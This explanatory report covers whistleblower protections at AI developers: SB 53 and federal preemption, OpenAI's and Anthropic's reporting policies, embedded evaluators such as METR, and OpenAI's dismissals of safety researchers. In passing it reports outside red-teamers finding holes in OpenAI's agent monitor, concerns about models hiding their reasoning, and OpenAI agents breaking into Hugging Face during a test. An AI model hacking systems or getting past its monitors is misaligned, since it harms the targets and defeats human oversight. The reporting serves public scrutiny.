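Utah state representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and would protect employees who disclose problems, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He withdrew an earlier version in 2026.

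### Could Congress displace SB 53?

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where this happens. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no clause that would replace state protections, so Californian employees could use both laws. Broader federal AI bills, however, could pre-empt SB 53.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state rules on AI model development for three years. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft's wording could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also had its own protections for whistleblowers, so employees would have had federal protections in place of any state ones it displaced.

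The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, which covers frontier models, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Whistleblowing is not among them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill would also leave generally applicable laws in place, and these should include section 1102.5.

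SB 53's whistleblower chapter could therefore stay in force but lose much of its use. It protects reports of catastrophic danger and reports that a company broke the law's transparency rules. If federal law replaced those rules, employees would have no state violations of them to report. The word "new" might save existing duties, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized". If Congress also passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, employees could report breaches of the federal rules instead.

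On 19 November Trahan proposed a change that would preserve more of SB 53. Under "floor preemption", state laws that protect people better than the federal law would remain in force, and the federal law would override weaker ones. She has released a summary but not the full text. Courts would still have to decide which law is stronger, and whistleblower rules are hard to rank. SB 53 guarantees an anonymous channel but excludes contractors, while a federal law might cover contractors without guaranteeing an anonymous channel.

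The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, as arguing that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order does not repeal SB 53, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that federal law or the Constitution overrides it.

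## Where can staff take a safety concern, and what may outside evaluators see?

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to give some of their staff an internal channel for anonymous reports, but it lets the companies decide who investigates them. Those choices matter because most whistleblowers go to their employer first. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), about three quarters of the people whose reports succeeded at the SEC in 2021 had first raised their concerns inside their company. Developers have also started to let outside safety testers into their offices and internal systems, which could reveal some problems without an employee having to report them.

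### How a concern moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Suppose the engineer whose test report shows a model breaking into hospital computer systems works at OpenAI, and the release is again a week away.

OpenAI would like employees to raise safety concerns about a launch first with their manager or in the meetings where colleagues discuss it, since judging the risk takes knowledge of the project. If that fails, or they feel uncomfortable trying it, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour reporting service that the company introduced in April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). Compliance runs the line and can use it to send employees questions without learning their names.

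OpenAI handles an employee's report differently depending on whether it concerns misconduct or a danger. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally breaking OpenAI's own AI safety policies, and OpenAI investigates credible reports of it. Investigators gather documents, interview the people involved and decide whether anyone broke a rule. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to send an update within 30 days.

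OpenAI classes a warning that a model is dangerous as an "AI Safety Concern" and does not treat its review of such concerns as a formal investigation. Compliance consults experts on the subject and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, it can close the matter. Otherwise it can take the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the leadership on the risks of new models, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The leadership can override the advisory group, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove that power.

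The engineer might therefore learn only that well-informed executives have decided to accept the risk. This is a defensible way to run a review, since a company can't reopen every technical dispute, but it doesn't give her a second opinion on whether the model is safe to release. She also has no promise of an answer before the release, because the two-day and 30-day deadlines appear only in the policy's section on misconduct. If she has evidence that a manager deliberately skipped a required test, she would do better to report that, because the policy, like the general whistleblower laws, offers more to someone who reports a broken rule than to someone who reports a danger.

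OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating a person from colleagues. Its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a dispute could depend on whether a bad review was honest. Staff may also report to any government authority without telling the company first. The policy does not give them the same permission to go to newspapers or safety organisations, though an appendix for the European Union describes the limited cases in which EU law protects public disclosure.

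The policy also lists leaking to the media, using unauthorised communication channels and taking documents out of the company's IT systems as misconduct, though it exempts taking documents where the law protects the person who took them. Compliance is one of the teams that investigate misconduct, so it could be reviewing an employee's safety warning while also investigating how she shared the evidence.

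Many staff discuss their worries outside official channels. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, researchers at several companies talked in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), based on interviews with a dozen employees. Six of those employees said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development. OpenAI's ban on unauthorised channels might cover an encrypted chat, depending on what employees share in it.

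### What the published policies leave out

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's earlier policy, a three-page document from 2024, against the EU's Whistleblower Directive and the best-practice principles of the anti-corruption group Transparency International. Specialists in whistleblowing and employment law contributed to the review. One of its main objections was that OpenAI's legal team, whose duty is to the company, controlled the process. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* made the same criticism.

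AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new 13-page version at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving AIWI's review. AIWI praised the new deadlines but did not mention that they are in the policy's section on misconduct.

AIWI also listed gaps in OpenAI's policy. The policy does not commit to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, although OpenAI may provide them in practice. It offers no appeal to someone who disagrees with the outcome and no separate route for accusations against senior leaders. AIWI doubted that an employee could enforce the ban on retaliation in court beyond what the law already guarantees, since most US technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

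Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. Other misconduct falls under policies that were not public at the time.

| | OpenAI (January 2026) | Anthropic (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, contractors and others who provide services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators |
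| What counts | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern about harm from OpenAI's technology | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who handles it | Compliance, with subject experts; possibly senior leaders or a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report is about that officer |
| Retaliation | Forbidden for good-faith reports | Anthropic regards internal reports of breaches as legally protected; AIWI was unsure on what basis |
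| Published results | No commitment | A commitment to monitor and review the policy, but not to publish the results |

At Anthropic, the hospital engineer could use this policy only if she connected her finding to a breach of the safety rules. Her report would go to an executive responsible for those rules, who would understand it quickly but might have approved the decision she is questioning.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI, so outsiders cannot compare them on these points. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it kept its policy private because it applied only to xAI employees. This explains little, since OpenAI published its policy even though it is also for the people who work for it.

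### The campaign for publication

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and legal scholars. At the launch, AIWI (2025) named OpenAI as the only leading developer with a public whistleblowing policy and said OpenAI had published it after the scandal over its exit agreements. The Information reported that a company it did not name sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

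The campaign grades companies only on openness. At the lowest level, a company discloses that it has a whistleblowing policy, as all six companies that AIWI tracks have done. At the next level, it publishes the policy. At the highest, it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, and how many whistleblowers later left the company. No AI developer had reached the highest level, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, although 54 percent of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

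AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This association doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines, but it suggests that a high number of reports isn't a sign that a developer is unsafe, and that having none is little evidence that it is safe.

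### Do staff trust the internal channels?

AIWI has interviewed current and former insiders at leading developers and run an anonymous survey. It concluded that a large share of insiders do not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using it. A former insider said that managers were automatically notified when someone took whistleblowing training. AIWI published these findings without giving a sample size or saying how it found respondents, so they show what some insiders fear but not how common those fears are.

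A larger survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, invites responses from staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Every question is optional, including the one about their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through particular routes, asks trivia questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. People who are already worried about safety still seem more likely to volunteer. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors "metadata on survey completion", which may deter the most cautious staff. AIWI plans to publish a report.

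*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety in meetings because they feared for their reputations. An anonymous hotline does not solve this problem, because a team usually needs to hear doubts about a test while it is still planning it.

Fear of the internal route has some basis. AIWI cites SEC figures in which 95 percent of retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. The figure sounds decisive, but most whistleblowers start internally anyway. If 75 percent of all whistleblowers did so, the two figures together would imply the following:

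- Internal reporters: 95 percent of the retaliation ÷ 75 percent of the people = 1.27
- People who went straight outside: 5 percent ÷ 25 percent = 0.2

People who reported internally would then be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. Another study that AIWI cites found that "over 90%" of retaliation cases followed internal reports, and at exactly 90 percent the ratio falls to three. Both ratios are rough because the 75 percent figure covers only successful whistleblowers. Part of the gap may also exist because employers never learn of some reports to regulators and so can't punish the people who made them. AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious.

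Its case studies are more hopeful. AIWI found that in all six cases where the whistleblower's name is public, the person tried internal channels before going outside, and the company eventually changed something. One of the six was Shane Jones, who warned that a Microsoft image generator produced violent and sexual pictures. But these are all cases that became known, and such a collection is less likely to include people whose warnings changed nothing or whose managers fixed the problem the same day.

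### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June, and the institute averaged their grades. Three of the four indicators in the category "Governance and Accountability" concern whistleblowing: whether the company's policy is public, the policy's quality, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. In this category Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

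The grades cover more than whistleblowing. The fourth indicator covers the company's legal structure and mission, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, whose policy is broader, may therefore be partly due to Anthropic's structure or record. The experts also have little to credit when a company discloses little. xAI, unlike the four companies above it in this list, did not answer the institute's survey.

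Meta is the clearest example of a company whose record conflicts with its whistleblowing policy. The institute called the policy's quality scores "reasonable" but said Meta undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Meta's record is probably a better guide than its policy for an employee deciding whether to speak.

In the 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute also scored the details of eight companies' systems. None received points for regular, role-specific training or for having an outside body certify that its system worked.

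### Anthropic's agreement with METR

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who has employee-like access to a developer's staff, systems or records. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October 2026 with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

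Reuters reported that METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead listed customer data, legally privileged information and "certain model architecture details" as things Anthropic could remove from METR's publications. An evaluator can judge whether an architecture creates a risk without being allowed to describe it publicly, but if it can't see the architecture, it has to take the company's word.

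Anthropic has a good reason to guard its model architectures, because they are easy to leak, but an architecture can also affect safety. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read, staff would find it harder to notice the model planning something harmful.

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, with different rules on who decides what the public may read.

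| Level | What evaluators see | Who decides on publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic, which must approve it | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| 2 | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can challenge publicly | None named |
| 3 | Nearly what an employee sees | The evaluator, on similar terms to level 2 | METR |

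Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. Suppose METR concludes that a safeguard fails because of a particular design choice, and Anthropic redacts the sentence describing that choice. METR could still publish its conclusion, state that it considers the redaction unjustified and explain what kind of information is missing, but it could not reveal the design. Under the terms Reuters reported, no third party settles such disputes, so the redaction stands even if METR objects, though a strong public objection could damage Anthropic's reputation.

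These terms followed a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

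Other critics told Reuters that evaluators can't be fully independent while the companies choose them. A redaction clause does not address this, because an evaluator that expects to lose its access after a harsh report might soften the report before anyone asks it to.

### OpenAI's exercise with METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI has also promised to bring in embedded evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It has already run a smaller exercise, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to catch its own AI agents misbehaving. METR reported on 22 October 2026 that they had found new vulnerabilities. In March, a METR employee had spent three weeks on similar work at Anthropic and also reported new vulnerabilities.

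Evaluators on visits like these can learn less than an embedded team can. Two people with three weeks can show that a monitoring system has holes, but they are unlikely to learn whether managers ignored an engineer who pointed out the same holes a year before.

They also raise the problem of redaction. Details of how to get past a monitor would help an attacker, and possibly a future model that reads them, but a reader may need the same details to judge how serious the weakness is. A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings told Reuters that valuable secrets overlapped with evidence of risk, which had led to disputes and redactions.

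An evaluator can reduce the harm from removing material by stating how much that material mattered. METR did this after an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the companies removed information important to the report's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but METR has less to gain than the companies from hiding a problem.

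### What evaluators can replace

An embedded evaluator can do some of what whistleblowers now risk their careers to do. At Anthropic, METR can compare a published safety claim with internal test results and report any discrepancy, without an employee having to copy files. It can also publish its findings, which an engineer in California could not safely do.

Under the arrangement, Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This explicit permission is valuable because contact with outside safety groups became part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals that same month.

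But six people cannot read everything a large developer writes. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators station permanently in big banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the flow of documents. Linwei Ding's case supports the objection, since Google had logs of his copying but needed a tip to discover most of it.

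Much of what a whistleblower knows is also undocumented. A manager may tell a tester aloud to leave out the worst result, or a team may drop a test because it expects the model to fail. An evaluator who reads the final report will find nothing wrong. Only someone who was there can tell the evaluator what to ask for, and that person needs to trust that the conversation will stay private.

Evaluators also become insiders, so a spy who wanted Anthropic's secrets could now target METR's staff as well as Anthropic's own. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

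The hospital engineer would still be taking a risk if she reported only to METR. If she worked at Anthropic, the company's invitation to share information should give her a defence against a claim that she broke confidentiality, at least for material METR may see. But SB 53 does not protect reports to outside safety organisations, so she would be safer if she first reported the same concern to her manager or the state attorney general.

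## What happened when OpenAI dismissed researchers for sharing information?

OpenAI has at least twice dismissed researchers whom it accused of giving confidential information to outsiders, in April 2024 and October 2026. Each time, dismissed researchers said that they had shared nothing secret and that the company was punishing them for raising concerns. OpenAI denies this in both cases.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's document

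The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner was on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but Silicon UK said it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

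In a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, covered in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and had sent it to three outside researchers for comments. By his account, staff did this routinely, and he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending it. He said that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because the company had already announced a four-year timetable for superalignment.

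He believed the real cause was a different document, a 2023 memo in which he argued that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign theft of its weights and methods. After a security incident, he gave the memo to board members. He said he received a formal warning for this, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again. If his account is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee for warning about the kind of theft its secrecy rules are meant to prevent. OpenAI disputes his account. A spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

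The Decoder also reported that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. Office politics is therefore another possible explanation for the dismissal, though nobody has produced evidence that it was the deciding reason.

### Three researchers who wanted models to stay readable

Since late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have worked through problems in writing before they answer. These written steps, called a chain of thought, let staff follow part of a model's reasoning and sometimes catch it planning to do something it shouldn't. A model designed to do more of this work internally and write less of it down could be more capable, but it would be harder to monitor.

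Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve this view into their models. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were all working at OpenAI by the time the question became urgent there.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published after their dismissal, describes their jobs. Korbak had investigated why reasoning had become less readable in OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class. Balesni tested whether models pursue goals their developers do not intend. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that took up the idea.

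The most detailed account of what happened next is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

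Greenblatt also had an official reason to talk to OpenAI staff. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face during a test. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its records for six days. METR hired Greenblatt to help interpret the logs, and OpenAI named Korbak as its technical contact for the work.

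OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he objected internally that METR would not get enough access. He messaged Greenblatt through OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

### From the Astra report to the phone inspections

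On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki publicly called the report "confused", though he too worried that companies might start racing to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

OpenAI's security investigators called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, a setting that deletes each message after a chosen time. Greenblatt denies being the source and told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters.

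About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The dismissals came before the Alfozan arrest, although the Free Press Journal places the case just weeks after it. OpenAI had found the recorder in the Alfozan case only the day before the dismissals, and no public information connects the two investigations.

The three describe different reasons for their dismissals, and OpenAI has commented on only parts of what they say.

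| Researcher | What the researcher says OpenAI gave as the reason | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | A breach of trust, because of how he communicated with METR and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI never specified what he had said or when | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the sole reason for the dismissals |
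| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked secrets | He had authorisation and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked for her access to be removed nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | It had no problem with the access itself |

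By Wang's account, her case doesn't involve an outside safety group. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that she had received the access for recruiting and opened the email in a phone app. OpenAI's comment makes her dismissal harder to understand. If the access was acceptable, the company must object to something else, perhaps how she used what she read, but it hasn't said what. Wang says she didn't share the contents with anyone.

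Headlines can also make the cases look more alike than they are. The title of Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, links the researchers to the Hugging Face investigation, but KJZZ reports that only two of the three took part in it.

### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, and published it on 8 October. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied being the source of The Information's story. They also wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had exceeded their mandate, and that they had discussed these contacts with board members and top executives.

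The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers keep talking openly with other safety specialists. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations. They argued that they had lost their jobs for conduct that was normal a month earlier, so remaining staff had to guess what was allowed.

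On 7 October, a research leader told staff in an internal memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The company replied publicly on 9 October. In the reply, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) printed in full, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The leaders promised to continue work on outside evaluation and monitoring, but did not respond to the request for clearer rules about outside contacts.

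### OpenAI's case

OpenAI says its investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also says it is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy banned unauthorised communication channels before the dispute. Such a rule is reasonable when staff discuss secrets that fit into a short message. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Anthropic likewise tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR. If messages disappear, a company can't later check whether an employee kept to the agreed subject.

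OpenAI can also point to a good deal of dissent it has tolerated. Hundreds of employees signed the pacing petition, and the company dismissed three people. According to Mowshowitz, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and was glad he was allowed to say so. The company still made him its contact for METR. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

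A company could plausibly keep the details private because former employees have a right to some privacy and a precise description of the leaked material might confirm a secret to competitors. Neither reason explains why OpenAI would refuse to tell the researchers themselves. Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to them with specific concerns.

### The researchers' case

The three say they have never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to talk to METR, which had brought in Greenblatt. Balesni says he had permission for his discussion with Greenblatt. He took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Disappearing messages would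 also protect OpenAI's secrets if somebody stole one of the phones.

They also point to how OpenAI handled the case. Korbak says managers gave him their reasons only orally and did not specify what he had said. None of the three received a written explanation of which information they had mishandled. According to UA.News, OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three broke. A vague accusation is almost impossible to rebut, especially if the accuser says the real breach was something the accused has not mentioned.

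Balesni called the stated reasons "pretextual" and wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The timing gives this suspicion some support. Korbak had challenged limits on METR's access, Balesni had campaigned against hard-to-monitor designs, and Wang had helped start a movement to slow the company's main work. The dismissals, all on one afternoon, removed several of OpenAI's most prominent internal advocates for outside scrutiny.

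But a genuine leak inquiry would probably have led to the same people. Staff who worry about a new architecture have to know something about it, and those who work with outside safety groups have the most opportunities to reveal it. The overlap between advocates and suspects is therefore weak evidence of retaliation on its own.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have shared information through an unapproved channel without revealing a secret, and managers might have overlooked the same conduct in an employee they found less troublesome. How OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing would be better evidence than either side's statements.

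Mowshowitz suggests the Aschenbrenner case may have made OpenAI more reluctant to give details. In 2024 Aschenbrenner could name the document and argue in public that it was harmless, which made the company look worse. If OpenAI did become more reluctant for that reason, its silence in 2026 is little indication of the quality of its evidence.

### What evidence would decide between the accounts?

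Most of the decisive records are in OpenAI's hands.

| What is not public | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| What information each researcher allegedly mishandled | A specific list, which an independent person could review in confidence |
| Whether Balesni's version of the proposal contained secrets | A comparison of the internal version with the one he gave Greenblatt |
| How far OpenAI had authorised the contacts | The messages that gave permission, and Korbak's instructions for working with METR |
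| What the Signal chats contained | Surviving messages or screenshots; notes made at the time would be weaker evidence |
| What Wang did with the executive's email | Mail logs, her request to the IT department and her report of the mistake |
| Whether OpenAI enforced its rules evenly | The treatment of other staff who used Signal with outsiders, including others questioned in the same inquiry |
| Who chose dismissal, and why | Internal messages between the managers who decided |

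Disappearing messages may have erased proof of a leak, which would have helped OpenAI, or proof that the researchers kept its secrets. The mail logs should be more reliable. Wang's account would be much stronger if they show that she opened one message and reported it within minutes, while hundreds of opened messages would support OpenAI.

In the statements quoted in the press, OpenAI does not accuse the three of being the source of The Information's story. Proof that someone else was the source would clear them of that suspicion, but it would not show whether they mishandled other information.

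### Did the law protect them?

Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI knew of no law that protected a disclosure to an outside safety organisation, and thought that probably none should. Bullock added that this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would withhold judgement until more was known.

METR and Redwood Research are private bodies, so they were not protected recipients. OpenAI's permission could make the contacts legitimate and give the three employees a defence against the claim that they broke a rule, but it would not make the conversations protected disclosures. The result might have been different if they had taken a safety concern to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals.

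The researchers would have a more promising argument if they relied on what they told people inside OpenAI. SB 53 can protect disclosures to senior executives, and all three researchers probably count as covered employees because they worked on the risks the law addresses. They could argue that OpenAI dismissed them for these internal warnings and used the outside contacts as an excuse.

The content of the warnings is a bigger problem, because they would have to describe a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Balesni's concern about designs that hide a model's reasoning relates to loss of control, but a court might find a proposal about future models too general. Korbak's complaint about METR's access does not by itself describe a danger or a violation. Wang's public support for pacing is even further from the kind of report the statute covers. None of the three says in their published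 accounts that they reported a breach of the law.

If a court found that one of the warnings was protected and had probably contributed to a dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. It would then have to produce details it has so far kept private. Without a retaliation claim, OpenAI has little to prove, since it can generally dismiss staff at will.

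The phone inspections raise a separate issue under Section 980 of California's Labor Code, which restricts employers' requests to see employees' personal accounts and messages. Employers may still request material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation, if they use it only for that investigation or a related proceeding. OpenAI could probably rely on this exception to ask about chats with a suspected leaker. Its case would be weaker if investigators had looked through unrelated conversations, but none of the three has publicly said that this happened.

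No lawsuit or agency complaint by any of the three had become public by the end of November 2026. They may still be considering one, or may have begun private arbitration.

### What followed

Within days of the first reports, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, accused OpenAI of apparently firing whistleblowers. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

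The letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so that models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its August reply to a previous letter from Casar. If the report is accurate, staff reported a real weakness internally, but this did not prevent the incident.

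OpenAI had until 13 November to answer, and no reply had become public by the end of November. The lawmakers could not compel a reply in October, when their party was in the minority. Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas once the new Congress meets in January.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that staff were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. These are second-hand reports from people in dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff since the dismissals. Mowshowitz observed that current employees had not commented publicly. Their silence could reflect fear, respect for the privacy of those involved, or ignorance of the facts.

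The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to shut out independent evaluators, but it did not shut them out entirely. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The agreements cover short projects with an agreed scope. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, and the company limits which staff they can talk to. Apollo, of which Balesni was a founding member, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. All three researchers criticised the terms as a retreat from Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

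Also on 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he blamed an internal culture that put growth and speed above safety, and called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found. The reported claims concern the hack and OpenAI's public statements, not the dismissals. But if the case proceeds to the exchange of documents, it could reveal internal records of safety staff's warnings.

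### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. He also criticised Anthropic's safety practices. Curi reports that several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns.

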